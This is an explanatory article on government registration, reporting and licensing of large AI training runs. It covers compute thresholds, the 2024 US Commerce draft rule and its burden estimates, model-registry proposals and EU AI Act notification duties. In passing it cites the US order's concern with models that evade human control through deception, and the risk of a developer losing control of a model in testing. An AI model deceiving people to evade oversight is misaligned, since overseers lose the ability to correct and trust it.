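# Registering and Supervising Large AI Training Runs: Registries, Regulatory Sandboxes and What They Cost

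## What registration, licensing and sandboxes are, and how a training run is measured

Registration and supervision of AI training runs are legal arrangements that let a government learn about, and sometimes examine or control, the making of the largest AI models. A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. Since the early 2020s, governments in the United States, Europe and Asia have proposed or adopted rules that require developers to report such runs, file documents about their models, or hand over a model for testing before release. Some proposals would go further and make developers wait for permission. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, a company volunteers for supervision, usually in exchange for some relief from the rules.

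### The training run

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed structure. Training software feeds data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error slightly, and repeats this for weeks. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage and usually the largest, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of them. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A leading run usually lasts two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

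Governments want early notice of a training run partly because so much money goes into it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that renting chips for a run at the size where recent US laws begin to apply would cost about $70 million, excluding salaries and preliminary experiments. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer settles the model's design one to three months before training begins. In the last two weeks before training, the developer has committed the chips and can estimate the size of the run with high confidence, so an official who asks for notice then is requesting a figure the company already has.

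The hardware is also hard to hide. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and in July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 of them. A developer needs a building, a power supply and a seller for that many chips, and often another company owns them, so outsiders can tell that a large project is under way.

Registering a training run also tells officials about a model before it has customers and before its developer can publish its parameters for download, which cannot be undone. Erben and colleagues concede that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so notice before a run gives officials time to prepare but little evidence about danger.

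### From notification to licensing

Suppose a developer plans to begin a large run in March and release the model in the autumn. Under a *notification* duty, the developer tells an authority that the run has met, or will meet, a legal trigger, and carries on. Under a *registration* duty, the developer must also file specified information, which might cover its owners, the size of the run and its safety plans. The authority may be able to punish a missing or false entry, but it does not decide whether the run may go ahead. A complete and honest entry satisfies the duty even if the model it describes is alarming.

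In *pre-release review*, government testers examine the model itself rather than documents about it. They get access in the summer, before customers do. Access for testing doesn't include the power to block a release, so the consequences of a bad finding depend on the rest of the law. *Licensing* does give the authority a veto, because the activity may not begin or continue without its approval.

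A licence can be required to train a model or to release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes release licences as closer to those in other high-risk industries. A development licence would let an authority check, before a run starts, that the developer can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks. The argument for requiring one is that controlling release alone may be inadequate for a model capable of large-scale harm. The paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that it could have overburdened developers of 2023 systems.

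Some writers see these duties as stages that a country might pass through. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a sequence in which companies first give the government advance notice of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments already do. This may explain some of the resistance to registries, since a company that is willing to register its runs may still oppose the stricter rules that could follow.

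Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, both told the US Senate that they supported licensing, at least in principle, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). A single law can also combine licensing with other duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 US proposal under which developers of smaller models would register in advance and run standard tests, while developers of larger ones would need a permit before training or deployment.

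### The sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. The company allows the regulator to examine the product closely and, depending on the scheme, receives a waiver, protection from penalties, or advice on how the law applies. Companies apply to join, and those that don't find the benefits worthwhile can stay out and follow the ordinary rules.

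A registration duty involves no such bargain. It imposes an obligation, even on developers who would rather not be seen. Only volunteers join a sandbox, so a government cannot use one to list all the large training runs on its territory.

A law could instead require developers to train or test their most powerful models in a controlled setting with officials present. Someone might call that a sandbox too, but **a sandbox and a mandatory supervised environment are different instruments**. In the mandatory version the developer cannot decline and need not get any relief. If it may not leave until the authority is satisfied, the arrangement is a licence under another name. Evidence that sandboxes helped financial start-ups therefore does little for the case for compulsory supervision, and objections to compulsion are no reason to reject a voluntary scheme. (Programmers use the word in yet another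 sense, for a sealed-off part of a computer where they run software they do not trust.)

### Why lawmakers chose computation

A law that requires large training runs to be reported has to define "large", and lawmakers have mostly done this by counting FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the laws count the total over the whole run. Chip makers quote operations *per second*, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and recent US laws use 10^26, ten times as much.

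Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for this choice in 2024. Computation is a single number that is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training, but can't estimate the number of users or, so far, most of what the model will be able to do. Outsiders such as compute providers, the companies that rent out large clusters of AI chips, can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but with the same methods, less computation generally means a weaker model. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

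Computation is linked to danger through scaling laws, the observed regularities in which models trained with more computation make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater potential for harm. Each step is loose, and Heim and Koessler called computation "a very crude proxy" for risk. They wanted thresholds to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look, and tests of the model itself to determine which precautions the developer must take. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment.

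A compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers changed it to seek toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of harmful candidates in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. Specialised models like this can use far less compute than any threshold lawmakers would set for general-purpose models. There is a separate, ongoing dispute about whether such thresholds still catch the right general-purpose models.

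### Estimating the size of a run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in all. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes roughly twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token.

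Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is almost ten times the EU line and just below the US one. If the developer then adds reinforcement learning that uses 10% more computation, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the US line. But if the law counts only pre-training, the same model stays below that line and the developer has no obligations under it.

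So it matters a lot which stages count. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more computation and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be burdensome. That was reasonable in 2024, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then used roughly 20% of the computation for its R1 model on post-training. Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have foreseen this shift a year earlier. Their study, which Heim co-authored, recommends counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. The European Commission (2025) recommends a broader count in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples they discard.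 They may leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

N counts only the parameters used to process each token. In many recent models, which have a "mixture-of-experts" design, these are only some of the total. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, using the total would overstate the compute tenfold, and the correct estimate would be 9.6 × 10^24, slightly under even the EU line.

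The formula works well for ordinary designs. Erben and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that included the extra computation that long texts require.

The other way to reach the figure starts from the machines:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × running time × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that peak. At 40%, about 31,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform our 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This method is attractive to a regulator because it requires no knowledge of the model's design, but it cannot distinguish between training techniques used on the same chips. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods' estimates can differ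 by a factor of two.

Neither gives an exact count. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance does not matter for a run far from a threshold, but in our example it gives a range from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, which includes the US threshold.

### What a duty costs

People who argue about the cost of registration often mean different things by "cost". *Administrative burden* is the time and money spent giving information to an authority through forms, records and answers to questions. *Compliance cost* is the whole cost of obeying a rule, which also includes tests, security measures, audits and delay. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a handbook for officials who assess new laws, illustrates the difference with air pollution. Keeping a register of a factory's emissions is an administrative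 cost, while fitting new filters to meet a pollution limit is an adjustment to the business itself and usually the more serious matter.

Officials estimate the administrative part with the standard cost formula:

yearly cost = hours per filing × hourly wage × number of filers × filings per year

The wage should include overheads. Suppose ten developers each file four times a year, and each filing takes 50 hours of staff time at $150 an hour. The industry-wide cost is 50 × 150 × 10 × 4, or $300,000 a year. The Commission then subtracts work that companies would do anyway. A developer already tracks its chip use for its own budget, and if that accounts for 20 of the 50 hours, the law adds a burden of $180,000 a year.

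UK officials use the method in the government's *Technical annex* on its plan to cut regulatory paperwork by a quarter. They estimate that new guidance for actuaries will save about 2,000 pension schemes 40 hours each, at £300 an hour. The total is £24 million, which they convert to about £6 million a year after adjusting for inflation and smoothing the sum over time.

The formula leaves out delay. The European Commission counts waiting time among "hassle costs" and notes that most assessments skip these because they are poorly defined. For a training run, that is a large omission. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $1.80 per chip per hour, the 31,000 chips in the example cost about $1.3 million a day. Leaving them idle for one day while an official considered an application would cost the developer more than four times what all ten companies spend on their filings in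 a year.

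## The American registry proposals and the reporting rule drafted in 2024

The United States came close to requiring regular reports on large training runs. Three writers proposed a national registry in July 2023, and by January 2024 the Commerce Department was questioning developers under a presidential order. The department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. A new president revoked the order four months later, while the rule was still a draft.

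### The call for a registry

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, officials could not easily find out who else was training a model as capable. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) argued that officials knew only what developers had chosen to disclose, and that developers could only guess what their competitors had. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology who had advised OpenAI since 2018, wrote the piece with Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published it.

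The proposed registry would cover models near or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government, without handing over the model or the data. A secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry. The proposal suggested that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the government begin before Congress passed a new law. It attached no safety standards to the registry, though it described the registry as a foundation for licensing if the need arose.

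Hadfield and colleagues expected most or all of the companies that complied to be harmless. They saw this as useful because a company that evaded so light a duty would deserve a closer look. But officials would need some other way to learn of unregistered models. The proposal relies largely on customers for this. Governments would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so buyers would ask developers for proof of registration.

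This is more than a filing duty, particularly as the proposal would also let officials de-register a model after an inadequate or deceptive disclosure. With both powers, an authority could take a model off the market. The scheme is still registration as long as officials can de-register a model only because its filing is bad, but it would become licensing if they could do so because an honest filing alarmed them.

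### Executive Order 14110

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, would have to report their training activities, the ownership and protection of the models' parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power. Commerce had 90 days to impose both requirements, according to a chart by the law firm Brownstein.

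The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards. Until Commerce chose other figures, the reporting duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The law firm Covington said in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that most AI systems might not be subject to these requirements.

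A separate provision of the order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report the name of any foreign customer training a model with more than 10^26 operations on a sufficiently large cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information.

Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Hadfield and colleagues had been right that officials could start with existing laws, but the next president could cancel Biden's instruction by signing an order.

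Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey went out on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The bureau later called it a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The Act forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the survey was.

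### How the draft rule would have worked

The bureau published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. It presented the rule as a continuing survey of the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were starting to build AI into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable and secure they were, and what an adversary might do with them. The bureau therefore classed its questions about safety tests as a matter of military supply.

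Either of two activities would have triggered a report:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

The bureau counted integer operations as well as FLOP, so a developer could not avoid the duty by switching to integer arithmetic. It also counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. The first trigger applied to any AI model, so a company could not skip the notice by arguing that its model was too harmless to be "dual-use", although the follow-up questions did concern dual-use models. Biological models above the lower threshold would get a separate survey.

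The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, so an American company could not avoid it by training abroad.

The executive order had set the connection-speed threshold for clusters at 100 gigabits per second. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that the draft rule raised it to 300. The higher threshold would exempt clusters with slower connections, which are less suited to training a single large model.

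The two triggers are closely related. A cluster at the limit has a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. If training achieves 40% of the peak, a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The owner of such a cluster can therefore complete a reportable run in a month. The limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, about the size of xAI's Memphis site at the time. The cluster of 31,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about 93 days for the same run. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but whoever trained the model on it would have to report the run.

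Under the rule, a company would email the bureau on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year about any reportable activity planned for the following six months. The developer from the previous section plans to begin a large run in March. Its 15 October notice would cover plans up to 15 April, so the bureau would learn of the run more than four months ahead.

The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of the parameters, the results of red-team tests, and other information bearing on safety, reliability or national security. The bureau could also ask about other topics. If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and another 14 each time the corrected version was still incomplete. If the bureau asked for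 clarification, the company would have seven days to respond but could request more time.

The developer could then go ahead, and the rule gave the bureau no power to delay or forbid the run, whatever the answers contained. The developer would keep reporting for as long as it had reportable activities, and then send a short email each quarter affirming that it had none. It could stop after seven such emails in a row, which would take almost two years.

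The six-month look-ahead gives less warning than it appears to, because Erben and colleagues estimate that developers settle a model's design only one to three months before training. If our developer decided on its March run only in late January, just after a notification date, the first notice would be due on 15 April, about six weeks after training began. A two-month run would be mostly over by then. This might not happen often, because companies usually arrange for the chips long before they settle the design, and the rule covered intentions as well as fixed plans. But a company that wanted to keep a run quiet could time its decision to fall just after a notification date.

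The penalty would not have deterred the company much. Mayer Brown gives the maximum as a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is about 1/7,000 of the roughly $70 million in chip rental for a run of this size. Prison is a serious threat to the person who signs a false filing, but for the company, the main consequence of breaking the rule would be damaged relations with the government.

### The official estimate of the burden

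The bureau estimated that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It put the number of companies above the thresholds at "between zero and 15", even though it had already surveyed the industry. The estimate works out to 333 hours per company if there were 15 and 1,000 if there were five. A count of zero would be inconsistent with the estimate, because no company would have to respond.

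The notice contains no wage and no sum in dollars. The bureau planned to use an existing clearance for its industry surveys, and it certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses, which meant it did not have to prepare the analysis of small-business costs that many rules require. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, 5,000 hours cost $750,000 a year:

| Companies reporting | Hours each per year | Cost each per year | Share of a $70 million run |
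|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $50,000 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1,000 | $150,000 | 0.21% |

Either sum is trivial for a company that can afford such a run.

It is harder to say whether 333 hours is realistic, because nobody could work out how long the answers would take before the bureau had settled the questions. Spread over four quarters, it comes to 83 hours each time, or about two weeks of one person's work. In that time a company would have to collect its plans from several teams, describe its physical and computer security, summarise its red-team results, have lawyers check everything and answer follow-up questions. A quarter with nothing new would take far less.

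The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told the bureau that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. It cited its members' experience but gave no figure of its own. Even if the official average is far too low, the paperwork would be cheap for a company doing a $70 million training run. At $150 an hour, the company would have to spend about 4,700 hours a year, fourteen times that average, before the paperwork cost 1% as much as the run.

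The count of hours excludes the bureau's own time for writing questions and reading answers, which would grow with every detail it asked for. It also excludes the cost of a leak. The filings would describe unreleased models and how their owners protect them, and a foreign intelligence service or a competitor might pay far more for that information than the filings cost to write. But the rule did not require new safety tests, only the results of tests the company had run. Companies also did not have to wait for an answer, so the rule involved none of the idle time that can make licensing expensive.

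### Requests for less and for more

CCIA supported the bureau's aim and objected mainly to the pace. It wanted reports once or twice a year, and 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. It also pointed out that the draft was unclear about what a company had to report for a cluster it had already reported and was still running. CCIA wanted the company to be able to confirm in one line that nothing had changed. That seems reasonable, and it would remove much of the repetition at no cost to the government.

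Yearly reporting would leave a gap because the rule covered only plans for the next six months. If companies reported each January, the bureau would get advance notice of runs planned for the first half of the year but might get none for runs in the second half. Reports every six months would cover the whole year, but a company could still plan, start and finish a two-month run between reports. Less frequent reporting would therefore require companies either to report their plans further ahead or to give separate notice before any run they had not already reported.

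CCIA's concerns about confidentiality are more persuasive. Under the draft rule, companies would email their first notice to a government address, even though the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive". CCIA asked for a more secure way to submit it, a published description of how the bureau would protect it, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. It also wanted common guidance on how to count computation, and a consultation before the bureau settled its standard questions.

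Open-source projects raised a different problem. The rule required questions about the "ownership and possession" of a model's parameters, and the Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, objected that a project with many informal contributors in several countries may have no clear owner. It feared that reporting duties would discourage people from taking part. (The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. It also argued for thresholds based on performance instead of computation, a dispute that a later section takes up.)

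In 2024 this burden was largely hypothetical. A loose group of volunteers was unlikely to have $70 million to spend on chips, and the largest openly released models came from companies such as Meta, which know what they own. Fine-tuning one of these models takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone may have a copy, so asking how the developer protects them makes little sense. The bureau could have written different questions for open models.

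The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, thought the draft required too little. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, said that important developments might occur within days, between quarterly reports. The institute wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. It also wanted each company's first report to describe all its existing safety and security practices, because officials who don't know these can learn little from the company's plans for the next six months.

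Chaudhry's requests about testing are more demanding. Companies often report average results, and an average can hide the one attempt in a hundred in which a model gave real help with a weapon. Chaudhry therefore asked for the raw data, including anomalous results, and for anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any financial ties to the company. An official could then tell whether a tester who failed to get dangerous help from the model was an experienced virologist or someone with no relevant training.

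Granting Chaudhry's demands would increase the hours companies spend on reporting, though perhaps by less than it seems, because a company that has run the tests already has the data. Much of the extra work would fall on the government, which would need people able to interpret the results. The bureau would also hold records of successful attempts to extract dangerous help from a model. Those are about the most damaging records it could leak, so CCIA would have a stronger case for demanding better protection.

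The institute also proposed a confidential channel for employees who think their company's report is misleading. It proposed a registry of large collections of AI chips as well, with reports from chip makers and data centres that officials could compare with those from developers. Both measures would help officials catch false declarations.

### A registry of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month as the draft rule, gives a detailed design for a registry. Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is in effect a fuller version of the 2023 proposal. Its scheme is quite different from the bureau's.

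McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before the public gets access to it. They rejected earlier registration for now because a developer cannot report on a model's capabilities before the model exists, and many experimental models never reach the public, so early entries would be unreliable and numerous. Their registry would therefore contain more information about each model than the bureau's first notices could, but it would miss any model that its developer keeps for internal use. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing, and they want governments to eventually look into development as well.

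They offer example thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- 10^26 FLOP of training computation;
- 10^14 tokens of training data;
- 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- 10^23 FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, or has been shown to make dangerous work in one easier.

The second and third catch models that the first would miss. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10^14 tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by the formula C = 6ND. It would fall below the bureau's threshold but still have to register under this scheme because of the amount of training data.

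The fourth may cover some models deployed before 2024, although the paper's values were chosen to exclude them all. A run of 10^23 FLOP is a thousandth the size of one at 10^26 and would cost about $70,000 at the same rental price. Many models from 2023 were larger than that, and the paper itself cites reports that ChatGPT could write malware. If writing malware counts as lowering the barrier to a cyberattack, the registry would be considerably longer than intended.

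A full entry gives the developer's legal identity and contact details and states whether the model is open-source. It also lists the model's size, an outline of its design, the hardware, the computation used in training and post-training, and the amount, type and origin of the data. The developer also describes its security, what the model does, the results of any evaluations and how it monitors the model after release. A developer already has most of this information. Evaluations could be expensive, but the developer has to report only those it has carried out.

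A developer could register a family of similar models under a single entry to reduce the work. It would file a full new submission only when a version exceeded the family's previous best by a set margin, for instance 20% in size, computation or training data. For lesser versions, it would report only the names. The strictest requirement that applied to any member would apply to the whole family, to discourage companies from putting all their models in one. Developers would check their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues criticised the bureau's quarterly schedule as a source of "constant administrative pressure" that would yield little extra information about safety. This criticism is fair for a list of released models, which change slowly, but weaker for the draft rule, which was meant to inform the bureau of runs that might begin and end within a few months.

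They firmly oppose including licensing or mandatory standards in the registry, because tests of AI safety are still too immature to support either. They also deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Their list of measures a registry might make possible does include licensing, compulsory off-switches and government audits. They want such measures only if evidence shows a need, so the two positions are compatible, but a company that suspects registration will lead to stricter rules can find support for that suspicion in their report.

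This design has much tougher enforcement than the draft rule. Businesses and other users would have to check that any model large enough to qualify was registered, and would face fines if they used one that was not. The public could look up whether a model was registered, but the rest of its entry would stay confidential. McKernon and colleagues compare the duty to check to that of banks to verify their customers, and of American employers to verify that the people they hire may work in the country. They expect it to work best on large buyers, such as phone makers and search engines, and see little point in prosecuting ordinary users.

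As a second line of enforcement, the registry proposals would fine developers a share of their annual revenue. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4%, and Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 was roughly 2% of its revenue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, even a 1% fine would be $100 million, ten thousand times the maximum under the draft rule. Only Congress could create such penalties, so the registries would have taken much longer to set up than the draft rule.

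McKernon and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of food facilities, drug makers and medical devices. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, suppliers must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year and provide data on its toxicity. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register which ones they hold, who has access and how they secure them, and officials verify this with inspections and background checks. McKernon and colleagues conclude that AI has abnormally little oversight for an industry of its importance.

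These cases show that registers are common and that industries can operate under them, but most of these registers are part of a stricter system. A drug company needs approval to sell a new drug, and the most worrying chemicals need special authorisation under REACH. McKernon and colleagues propose only a register, and it is hard to know how much of the safety in these industries comes from registers and how much from the approvals and inspections around them. They also acknowledge that the comparisons support earlier registration than they recommend, since drug companies register before clinical trials begin and pesticide makers register before manufacture.

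### Revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other directives. A memorandum issued the same day put pending rules on hold for review, according to the law firm Covington's *President Trump's Executive Orders and Memoranda* (2025).

The bureau seems never to have issued a final version of the proposed rule, and a proposed rule is not legally binding. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, although the archive's copy of the text dates from November 2024. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, has no entry for it under Commerce. Neither record rules out that the bureau quietly withdrew the proposal.

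After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the bureau no longer had instructions to question AI developers, but it could still legally do so. Its authority to survey industry came from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order, which the revocation did not affect. State legislators later used the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order in their own laws.

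## The European Union's duty to notify the largest models

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office runs the scheme. Articles 51 to 55 of the Act set out the procedure and the safety duties that come with it.

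### Which models the duty covers

The Act places its duties on a model's *provider*. This is usually the developer, but it can also be a company that pays someone else to build the model and offers it under its own name. A company based outside the EU becomes subject to the Act when it makes a model available there, whether as a download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot.

The duty applies only to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A large model that can only transcribe speech would pass this test but still fall outside the Act because its abilities are too narrow.

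The notification duty applies to a much smaller group, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also add a model to the group by its own decision.

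The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it.

### Notice within two weeks

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The second date matters more in practice, because developers reserve chips long before a large run and the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total computation before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then. Otherwise, the provider must track its computation for as long as the model is in development or use, because later reinforcement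 learning may take the total over the threshold.

The developer from the earlier examples plans a run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP for March. If it settles the design on 1 February, its notice is due by 15 February, before training starts. Under the American draft rule, the same notice might not have come until 15 April. The European deadline runs from when the developer knows its model will meet the threshold, so the developer can't wait for a set reporting date. But an official who suspected a late notice would need the company's internal records to prove when it knew.

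The notice is short. The provider must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and describe how it arrived at the estimate. It reports most details of security and testing under the safety duties described below. The provider can start training without waiting for an answer.

### Contesting the label

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to support this argument with evidence, which for an untrained model means forecasts of benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's design, data and training methods. A provider that contests the systemic-risk label therefore discloses far more than one that accepts it.

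The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it sees safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. Biden's executive order treated safeguards in the same way.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider of its decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

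The standard of comparison, "the most advanced models", rises as the technology improves. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could have been among the leaders in 2023 and be far behind them in late 2026, which would give its provider a good case. So the procedure can make up for an outdated threshold one model at a time, but slowly, because each such provider has to gather evidence and obey the rules while it waits, and officials have to study each case.

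### Designation and the public list

The threshold will also miss some capable models, and the Commission can designate these itself. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include a model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. Six months after designation, a provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when it should have, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

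The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which has the text as amended up to July 2026, includes a duty to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. There seems to be no public figure for how many models providers have notified or how many are on the list. The Commission's accounts of the procedure and of the start of enforcement give neither number. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that in September the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

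This secrecy makes the scheme hard to judge from outside. A published count of notices would not reveal any company's secrets, and outsiders could compare it with the tens of models expected to pass the threshold. The count might still leave out some older models, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

### What counts towards the total

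Under the Commission's broad way of counting, described in the first section, a developer that builds a model by merging or extending existing ones must also count the computation that went into them. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The provider doesn't have to count the computation used to train the teacher, but it must count the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher, even for samples it throws away.

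Suppose our developer uses its 400-billion-parameter model to teach a student with 50 billion parameters, and trains the student on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The teacher writes half of those tokens. Generating text takes only forward passes, at 2N operations per token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although its teacher was trained with almost ten times the threshold. If the teacher had instead generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer had kept only the better half, generating them would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would then be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

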